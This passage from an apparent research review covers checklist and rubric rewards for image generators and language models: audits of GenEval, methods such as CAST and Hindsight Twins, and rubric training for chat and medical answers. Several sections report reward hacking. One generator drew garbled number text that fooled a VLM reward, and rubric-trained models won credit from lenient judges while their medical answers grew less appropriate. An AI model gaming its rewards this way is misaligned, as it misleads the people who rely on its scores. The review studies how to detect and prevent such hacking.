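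The geometric mean also depends heavily on how low a probability the VLM assigns to a failed requirement. If the probability for the tenth requirement drops from 0.05 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls from 0.74 to 0.50. Two images with the same fault can therefore get very different scores. Because $N$ is the same for all images of one prompt, the geometric mean ranks them in the same order as the product of the probabilities.

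To test Soft-TIFA, Kamath, Chang and colleagues had people check generated images against every requirement in the prompt, and counted an image as correct only if it met them all. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct image would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With the VLM Qwen3-VL answering the questions, this happened 94.5% of the time for Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, 93.0% for its arithmetic mean, 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, and 91.6% for TIFA. Separate questions helped more with an older VLM, Qwen2-VL, where the geometric mean got 93.0% and VQAScore 87.0%. With GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better.

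These percentages probably overstate how well the scores would guide training. The two images in a pair can come from different prompts, and long prompts fail far more often than short ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's results, a scorer that ignored the picture and gave lower scores to prompts with more requirements would rank about 75% of pairs correctly. Reinforcement learning compares images made for the same prompt, which is a harder test.

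### How far the original GenEval had drifted

Detectors and VLMs learn from the images available when they are trained, but generators change afterward. To measure the effect on the original GenEval, Kamath, Chang and colleagues had three people judge each image from eight generators, collecting 23,226 annotations. The table gives the percentage of images judged correct for seven of the generators.

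| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were close to people's judgements for generators released before it, but up to 17.7 points too low for newer ones. The error differs between generators, so it also distorts comparisons. GenEval put Qwen-Image 6 points ahead of Gemini, while people found them about equally accurate. In one image, GenEval's detector mistook a correctly drawn toothbrush for a bird, probably because the toothbrush was in the sky and the detector's training photographs showed toothbrushes in bathrooms and hands.

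A generator trained on GenEval's own checks could therefore raise its score by drawing objects that the detector recognizes more easily, without getting more images right. But the gap was only 5 to 7 points for the two Stable Diffusion 3 models in the audit, so easier detection is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 63% to 95% that Flow-GRPO achieved with a closely related model.

Many generators now work from prompts that a language model has expanded with more detail. People judged 96.7% of Gemini's images from such prompts correct, so the old benchmark can show little further improvement.

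### Why most requirements can be right and most images wrong

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of requirements from three to ten. It covers 40 kinds of object, 18 attributes, counts from two to seven, six spatial relations and three verbs, such as "chasing". With expanded prompts, the best generator in the human study, Qwen-Image, met 85.3% of the requirements but met every requirement in only 35.8% of prompts.

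Most of this gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If each requirement succeeded 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, an image would meet all $N$ requirements with probability $0.853^N$, which is 62% for three requirements and 20% for ten. Averaged equally over the counts from three to ten, the probability is 38%, slightly above the measured figure.

The requirements aren't equally hard, though. The next table shows the percentage that two generators met when they worked from the original prompts.

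| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

At Qwen-Image's success rates for each requirement, it would render "four stop signs to the left of a brown giraffe" correctly about 36% of the time, and nearly all the failures would involve the count, the position or the colour. On prompts with ten requirements, Qwen-Image got 2% right and Gemini 4%. Multiplying their average success rates per requirement would predict 14% and 18%. Part of the shortfall arises because long prompts contain more counts and relations. Crowded scenes may also make each requirement harder to meet.

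### Longer and harder prompts in 2026

The prompts in Arena-T2I Hard, the checklist benchmark from Ban and colleagues, average about 430 words. The best of the 11 generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image, satisfied 85.5% of the questions, and the worst satisfied 52.3%. The same generators scored between 89% and 97% on DPG-Bench, whose prompts average about 70 words. Each Arena-T2I Hard prompt has about 30 questions, so even the best generator would produce a fully correct image less than 1% of the time if failures were independent. The true rate is probably higher because failures cluster, especially when an image lacks an object and therefore fails every question that depends on it.

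*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) makes its prompts hard by demanding precision instead of adding more requirements. Its 801 prompts describe images such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator, met every hard requirement in 23.9% of the scored tasks, and GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, reached 40.5%, but its pictures scored lower on looks than those of the two image generators.

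Part of the difficulty, then, is working out what to draw. A generator can hardly show 23 dice that add up to 131 without a suitable set of numbers, and rewriting the prompt can supply one. Rewriting helped very little with spatial and three-dimensional arrangement, so the main obstacle there still seems to be the drawing itself.

### The checklist as a reward

A checklist can also serve as the reward in training. RubricRL (2025) did this with a free-form list of criteria that, according to Ban and colleagues, doesn't separate faithfulness from looks. Their own reward is based only on questions about faithfulness and uses the same kind of dependency graph as DSG. A language model writes the questions once for each prompt, and a VLM answers them all together for each new image.

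They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps with one reward at a time and tested it on 1,000 prompts it hadn't seen. Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered the share of satisfied questions by about 14%, even though HPSv3's annotators had considered how well images matched the prompt as well as their appearance. Training on the checklist raised that share by 8% but didn't improve the HPSv3 or PickScore results.

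To get both, they combined the rewards using a method called GDPO. It rescales each reward within the group of images for a prompt before adding them up, so that the one that varies more doesn't dominate:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for image $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. The rescaling can also enlarge errors. If all the images in a group are equally faithful and the VLM misreads one, the group's checklist signal comes entirely from that mistake.

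With FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore alone lowered the share of satisfied questions by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone raised it by 6.8%. Training on both raised the share by 10.5% and the PickScore result by 3.5%. Surprisingly, adding PickScore made the images more faithful than training on the checklist alone did. PickScore may have helped because it is fairly good at detecting missing objects, but the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

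### A separate advantage for each requirement

Adding up the answers hides which requirement failed. Suppose a group has only two images for the stop-sign prompt, one with four signs and a grey giraffe and the other with three signs and a brown giraffe. Both meet five of the six requirements, so both have an advantage of zero and the generator learns nothing from them.

Yu and Lu designed CAST to use this lost information. For each requirement $k$, it rescales the VLM's probabilities within the group in the same way, which gives image $i$ a separate advantage $\hat A_k^{(i)}$. In the example, the first image gets $+1$ for the count and $-1$ for the colour. Simply adding these would still give zero, so CAST also works out which part of the image each requirement concerns. It runs the image and the prompt through the VLM and records how much attention the words "four stop signs" pay to each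 part of the picture. This produces a map $w_k$ whose average is 1. The training signal at location $p$ is then

$$M_p^{(i)} = \sum_k \hat A_k^{(i)}\, w_{k,p}^{(i)}$$

Suppose the signs and the giraffe each fill half the picture, and each map has a weight of 1.8 on its own object and 0.2 on the other. The first image's signal is $+1.6$ over the signs and $-1.6$ over the giraffe. Training makes that arrangement of signs more likely and that giraffe less likely.

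CAST also limits when randomness is added to image generation during training. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness to produce alternative images to compare. Yu and Lu found that the main layout is settled in the first 10% to 20% of the generation process, so they add randomness at only two consecutive steps in that period.

The comparison between CAST and Flow-GRPO used the same training prompts, early steps and budget of 2,048 images for both. One version of Flow-GRPO used the LAION aesthetic score as its reward, and the other used the average of the requirement scores. The table gives Soft-TIFA scores on GenEval 2, out of 100.

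| Training | FLUX.2-dev, overall | Counts | Positions | Qwen-Image-2512, overall | Counts | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 78.0 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| Flow-GRPO, aesthetic score | 81.9 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, average of requirements | 84.5 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 58.6 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 72.4 | 60.5 |

Training on the aesthetic score left Qwen-Image-2512 about as accurate as before and made FLUX.2-dev slightly worse. Both outcomes are consistent with the covariance account. CAST raised both generators' overall scores by about 2.8 points, roughly twice as much as Flow-GRPO did with the same information about requirements. On 50 hard prompts that Yu and Lu had selected before training, CAST's gain was 1.93 times Flow-GRPO's for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times for Qwen-Image-2512.

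Both parts of the method seem to matter. With FLUX.2-dev, separate advantages scored 85.1 without maps, 85.0 with maps shuffled between requirements, and 86.0 with correctly matched maps. This is good evidence that the attention maps carry useful information about location, since shuffling them would not have lowered the score if they only added variety to the signal.

The absolute gains are small, however, and positions barely improved with Qwen-Image-2512. The reported variation comes from generating the test images four times, so it doesn't show how much the results would differ if the training were repeated. The same VLM scored the images in both training and testing. Some of the improvement could therefore be specific to that VLM, although scores on a separate benchmark of overall quality also rose slightly.

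### Feedback on regions and wording

People can mark the faulty parts of an image themselves. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) collected such marks on about 18,000 images. Annotators marked regions that looked implausible or didn't fit the prompt, and words in the prompt that the image had missed or misrepresented. A model trained on these marks could predict faulty regions in new images, so that only those regions could be redrawn. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) used predicted regions to fine-tune a generator. As Yu and Lu note, Focus-N-Fix uses one map for all the problems in an image, while CAST uses one for each requirement. An advantage of human marks is that they also cover faults that no requirement mentions, such as a bent tennis racket.

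A VLM can also describe the error in words. If a generator draws three monkeys for "four brown monkeys", a VLM critic can write a more explicit prompt, and the generator can learn to produce from the original prompt what it would produce from the new one. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious side effect. The critic's prompt described four monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light, and a generator trained on such prompts learned the scenery along with the number.

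Their solution, Hindsight Twins, asks the critic for a description with a gap in it. Filling the gap with "four" gives a corrected prompt $r$, and filling it with "three" gives a twin $\tilde r$ that describes what the generator actually drew. With $v(\cdot)$ again for the generator's predicted direction, now under a given prompt, and $c$ for the user's prompt, the training target is

$$v^* = v(c) + \lambda\, w\,\big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big]$$

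where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $w$ is larger at high noise levels, when the layout forms. The log and the sunset appear in both $r$ and $\tilde r$, so they largely cancel, much as an image's general appeal cancels when a scorer compares two captions for it.

The team trained on half of GenEval 2's prompts and tested on the other half. The geometric-mean score rose from 33.9 to 45.3 for Qwen-Image-2512, from 19.6 to 30.7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and from 23.5 to 25.4 for the smaller FLUX.2-klein. The three generators also gained 8.8, 12.5 and 3.0 points when scored by a VLM from a different family that was not used in training. This is stronger evidence than CAST's that the images themselves improved.

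To test the side effect, Li and colleagues told the critic to put warm sunset light in every description. Generators trained on the full descriptions, or on the difference between the full description and a minimal description of the error, then produced sunset light in more than 82% of their images. With Hindsight Twins, 1.2% to 2.4% of images had it, about the same as before training.

The sunset experiment also shows a weakness of checklists. In one of these runs, Qwen-Image-2512's score rose from 31.8 to 37.6 even though most of its images had come to show sunsets. Soft-TIFA checks only whether the requested things are present, so it doesn't score unrequested lighting.

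### What the list leaves out

A requirement missing from the list has no effect on the score. GenEval 2 avoids omissions by generating its prompts and questions from the same templates, but this is impossible for prompts that people write. Its templates also contain no styles or backgrounds, so it could not test the white background in the stop-sign prompt.

Ban and colleagues tested how much their results depend on which language model writes the checklist. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3 Pro, every generator's score fell by 5 to 9 points, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but a score such as 85.5% is only meaningful alongside the checklist used to produce it. The test doesn't cover requirements that both language models omit. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) also uses a new rubric for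 each prompt instead of one fixed set of criteria, which allows unusual requirements but makes scores harder to compare across prompts.

### Whether the answers are right

Early VLMs made many mistakes with these questions. The VLM that Hu, Liu and colleagues recommended in 2023 agreed with people on 84.5% of them. Saxon and colleagues then tested whether question-based scores were worth the much greater computation they require. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts, each with a set of images ordered by number of errors. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", an image without the bear has one error, and an image that also lacks the lights has two. A good metric should give lower scores as errors increase.

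The table shows how well several metrics did this, as a rank correlation multiplied by 100. The first column covers errors that the researchers produced on purpose by altering the prompts, while the last covers mistakes that generators made on their own.

| Metric | Planned errors | Photographs | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 72.6 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
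| TIFA with GPT-4V | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 |
| DSG with mPLUG | 74.6 | 65.3 | 58.4 |
| DSG with InstructBLIP | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

Question-based metrics did well on planned errors, which often involved a missing object. On natural errors, most were no better than CLIPScore, and the best was less than 4 points ahead. Saxon and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore was good enough for the purpose, or even preferable. They also reported that CLIPScore separated neighbouring error levels better, but their separation measure ignores which level scored higher. If each level has only one image, any difference in score counts as perfect separation, which favours metrics that rarely produce ties. They point out that their ranking measure has the opposite bias, because it penalizes continuous scores for giving different values to images with the same number of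 errors.

No single scorer handles every kind of error, so *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) selects a combination of scorers based on agreement with human judgments and uses it to optimize the starting noise of several candidate images. This raised SD-Turbo's average score on T2I-CompBench++ from 0.39 to 0.57. Across the generators tested, colour, shape and texture improved more than counts and positions.

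Newer VLMs probably change the result of T2IScoreScore. In Saxon and colleagues' own table, replacing mPLUG with GPT-4V raised DSG's result on natural errors from 58.4 to 73.0, although they expected little from better VLMs. Ban and colleagues compared VLMs with a human annotator on 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.0% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. Running current VLMs on T2IScoreScore's natural errors would show how large their advantage over CLIPScore is now, which Ban and colleagues didn't test.

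The VLM's accuracy still depends on the question. On GenEval 2, it gave verbs such as "chasing" an average score of 31.4, while people judged the images correct 65.0% of the time. A generator trained on those answers would often go unrewarded for a correct image. The form of the question may matter too. To check a request for three dogs, *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) asks the VLM how many dogs it sees, so the question doesn't reveal the expected answer.

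Hu, Bell and Zheng go further by requiring the VLM to identify the evidence for its answer. To count dice, their program draws a box around each one and has the VLM check that each box contains a die, repeating this until the boxes are right or it reaches the limit on attempts. Ordinary code then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. On 117 hard questions, the VLM's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly and 91.5% with this procedure.

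The procedure needs an average of 59.5 VLM calls per image, which would take a lot of compute in reinforcement learning. It also drops a task when the boxes can't be confirmed. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their published scores may be too high if the dropped images were mostly bad ones.

### Random mistakes and learned tricks

With 18 questions per image, a random error rate of 8% would give a single image's score a standard deviation of about 0.06, roughly the value of one requirement. But such errors tend to average out over thousands of images. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing some of their critic's corrections with corrections meant for other prompts. With a quarter replaced, the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell only from 30.9 to 30.4, and with half replaced it fell to 28.4.

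Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a generator can learn to cause them. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023), which introduced DDPO, used a VLM to reward a generator for drawing a requested number of animals. The generator learned to add garbled text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals, and the VLM gave it credit. A current VLM may not make that mistake, but asking separate questions doesn't rule it out. In the stop-sign example, a large "4" painted in the corner might raise the probability of the answer "four" even if the image has no fourth sign.

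Comparing the VLM's answers with a detector's count during training could catch such a trick, since a stop-sign detector doesn't count a written number as a sign. People would still need to check some of the images, because the detector and the VLM can miss the same errors.

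## Feedback by passage and by checklist for language models

Developers can also score a language model's answer passage by passage, so that a false sentence loses reward while the true sentence after it gains some. Or they can check the whole answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt.

### Scoring each passage

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark the errors in answers that a small language model had written from supplied source texts. The team then trained three reward models, each for its own length of text:

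- **Relevance:** each sub-sentence, cut at commas and semicolons, gets +1, or −1 if it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- **Facts:** each sentence gets +1, or −1 if the source texts contradict it or don't support it.
- **Completeness:** the whole answer gets one score, learned from pairs in which one answer left out less than the other.

Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, gives the language model this reward at token $t$:

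$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Reward model $k$ scores segment $j$ of the answer and assigns the score to the segment's last token, $T_j^k$. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is a KL penalty applied to each token.

The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence wrongly says that it takes longer, and the second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. Both are relevant, so the first earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A single negative score for the whole answer would not show which sentence was wrong.

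On 200 test questions, people found fewer factual errors after this training than after training on ordinary preferences from the same annotators. They judged the new method's answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred the new method's answers in 30.5% of comparisons and the other answers in 24.5%, a difference of 12 questions that could easily be chance. Each kind of feedback took annotators about six minutes per question.

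Changing only the weight on relevance made answers longer or shorter.

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Sub-sentences judged relevant (%) | Sentences judged factual (%) | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7 | 76.0 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5 | 86.0 | 0.24 |

The relevance model penalizes background information, so giving this model more weight produces short, direct answers that leave more out. These answers also contain more factual errors, probably because the language model takes less from the source texts.

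Wu, Hu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time, which directly tests what happens to a property when the reward no longer measures it.

| Reward models used | Average length | Relevant (%) | Factual (%) | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 97 | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.07 |
| All three | 102 | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 |
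| Without facts | 78 | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.12 |

Relevance and factual accuracy fell well below their starting levels when they were not rewarded. Without the relevance model, the language model copied large parts of the source texts, which made its answers very complete. Completeness held up without its own reward, so not every unrewarded property degrades. These measurements come from the reward models themselves, and the relevance model is right only about 70% of the time, but the fall in relevance from 51% to 25% is too large to dismiss.

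### From an instruction to a checklist

None of these three reward models is meant to check whether a summary has exactly three bullet points. A checklist can include this requirement because a language model writes a new list for each prompt.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct an instruction and several answers of varying quality. The model wrote yes/no questions covering the ways an answer could fail, and gave each question an importance from 0 to 100. The same model then scored new answers on each question from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 of these scores. When a program could check a requirement exactly, the team averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the model's score. An answer's total score is the average across all questions, weighted by importance.

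Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually from a reference answer. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall names a mistake, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it. If $c_k$ is 1 when a judge finds criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, the reward is

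$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

They also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for one rating from 1 to 10.

Suppose a user asks for a jargon-free summary of a drug trial that has exactly three bullet points, is at most 80 words long, and states which ages the trial covered. One summary is fluent but has four bullet points and omits the ages. A plainer one meets every requirement except that it uses one technical term. A learned reward model might give the fluent summary 2.1 and the plainer one 1.6, and training would then favour the fluent one. The table shows how each checklist method scores both summaries, using invented judgements.

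| Requirement | Importance | Fluent | Plain | Label and weight | Fluent | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullet points | 100 | 15 | 95 | Essential, 1.0 | No | Yes |
| At most 80 words | 80 | 95 | 95 | Important, 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| No jargon | 60 | 95 | 60 | Pitfall, 0.9 | Yes | No |
| States the ages | 100 | 10 | 95 | Essential, 1.0 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **46** | **89** | | **0.44** | **0.75** |

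The fluent summary gets 15 for its bullet points, the average of the program's 0 and the judge's 30. Both methods rank the plain summary first. But a third summary that met every requirement except stating the ages would score 0.72 by Gunjal and colleagues' formula, almost as high as the one with a single technical term.

### Gains over a single score

Viswanathan and colleagues generated two answers to each of many instructions from real chats and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model during training. In other runs, two learned reward models chose the better answer, or the 72-billion-parameter judge chose it without a checklist.

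| What chose the better answer | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a list | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well answers follow stated requirements, and the last two measure general quality. Only the checklist avoided a loss on IFEval under strict scoring, and only the checklist raised the FollowBench score. Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title holds for following instructions but not for everything a user might want.

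The largest gain was on FollowBench's "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer must cover, such as a requirement to consider inflation when answering a question about interest rates. The checklist raised the success rate on these from 60.0% to 66.4%, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. The IFEval score fell to 69.5% when the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the checklists from the instruction without seeing sample answers.

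Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubrics with a judge's rating from 1 to 10, not with a learned reward model. They tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Reinforcement learning on the rating alone scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see a reference answer. When the judge also had a rubric, the score was 32.0% if the rubric's writer had no reference answer and 35.9% if it had one. A reference answer therefore helped about as much as a rubric written without one. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them, but the method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test.

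A newer comparison on chat favours the learned score. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics, and its average ArenaHard score rose from 61.8 before training to 67.4 late in training. Training on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B instead gave 77.1, and adding the two rewards gave 78.1. ArenaHard measures overall quality, so this doesn't contradict the checklist's advantage on exact requirements.

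Checklists can also direct feedback to specific passages. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a model to find the words relevant to each constraint, so two answers that satisfy the same number of constraints can produce different training signals. It reports better instruction following than training with scores for whole answers.

### Credit for content that is missing

The usefulness of a checklist depends on how accurately the judge applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics and had three stronger models recheck the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with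 no upward trend.

The team sorted 53,447 of these wrong credits by type. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a trial's size when the criterion asked for its size and age range. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In the other 29%, the answer made a related claim or only touched on the topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

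To test judges, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed the generic statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but the judges evidently rely heavily on whether an answer sounds relevant.

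In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. An answer that only mentions regional differences in guidelines still gets the credit.

### Qualities that no criterion mentions

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly does not assess what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the original model with the one produced by medical training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale of 1 to 7, the panel's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

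The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or for leaving something out. Longer answers can mention more of the required items, so more concise answers would tend to get lower rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they didn't change the balance of criteria and retrain.

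*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to isolating a cause. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The "coverage" set contains detailed criteria like those used in training. The "appropriateness" set contains criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the team kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

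| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the team's method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum of the criteria improved coverage but halved appropriateness. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

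The team also edited the untrained model's answers to see what raised or lowered the reward. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

An answer gets the weight of an all-or-nothing group only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the bullet points and the ages formed such a group in the drug-trial example, the summary that omitted only the ages would score 0.44 instead of 0.72, while the one with a technical term would still score 0.75. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Even with all these changes, appropriateness remained far below its level before training. The untrained model's answers met few of the detailed requirements, so their caution may explain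 part of that gap.

The harm also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two language models that compared answers without a rubric both favoured the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science, one favoured the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so judging overall quality isn't a neutral standard either.

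A quality can decline during training even when the checklist includes it. Xia and colleagues sorted their chat criteria into five broad qualities and found that any one prompt covered only some of them. As the total rubric score rose during training, the score for conciseness criteria fell. To counter this, they rescaled each quality's score within a group of answers, as GDPO does when it combines several rewards, and averaged the results equally. The late-training ArenaHard average rose from 67.4 to 72.5, and final answers were 13% shorter. Averaging without rescaling lowered the ArenaHard average to 64.8.

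Criteria can also disappear or get the wrong weight before training begins. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to write rubrics added more general qualities and dropped constraints tied to the prompt. A limit of three bullet points, for example, could be lost this way. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more weight to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

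### Revising the list

Viswanathan and colleagues met this kind of problem early, when their model began to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a criterion of maximum importance to every list, requiring a direct response without excess or off-topic material. But a fixed criterion can only address faults that developers expect. Gunjal and colleagues got the same results with and without pitfalls, and they suggest that language models have trouble predicting which mistakes will matter.

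An answer that says nothing satisfies every prohibition. *Rubricon* (2026) therefore tells its rubric writer to replace "does not fabricate data" with a requirement to use the specific values in the prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against checklists that test only whether an answer mentions something, and calls for criteria about relations within the answer, such as whether its causal links hold.

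Other developers revise the list as training reveals new faults. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had a language model compare pairs of answers during training and write new criteria from the differences. Their models did better than those trained on fixed, human-written rubrics, even when the test contained none of the new criteria. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu keeps adding rules against tricks the model has started to use. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead leave out a random part of the list at each step so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. When Xia and colleagues tried this with half the criteria, the late-training ArenaHard average rose from 67.4 to 69.5.

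Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric combines revision with stricter judging. The judge scores whether the answer satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three scores counts:

$$\rho_k = \min\big(u_k^{\mathrm{sat}},\, u_k^{\mathrm{cov}},\, u_k^{\mathrm{sup}}\big)$$

After each stage of training, a language model rewrites ambiguous criteria, and groups of criteria that the model being trained often fails receive more weight. A rewrite takes effect only if it keeps the criterion's original meaning and makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges.

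With Qwen3-4B, this method reached 13.0% accuracy on the hardest HealthBench conversations, compared with 10.6% for ordinary training with a fixed judge. Removing the revisions and new weights lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. But Dr. GRPO, a different training algorithm without revised criteria, reached 13.3%. Restarting training with the final revised list gave only 9.0%, so the list alone doesn't explain the gain. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they follow the model's current mistakes. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.
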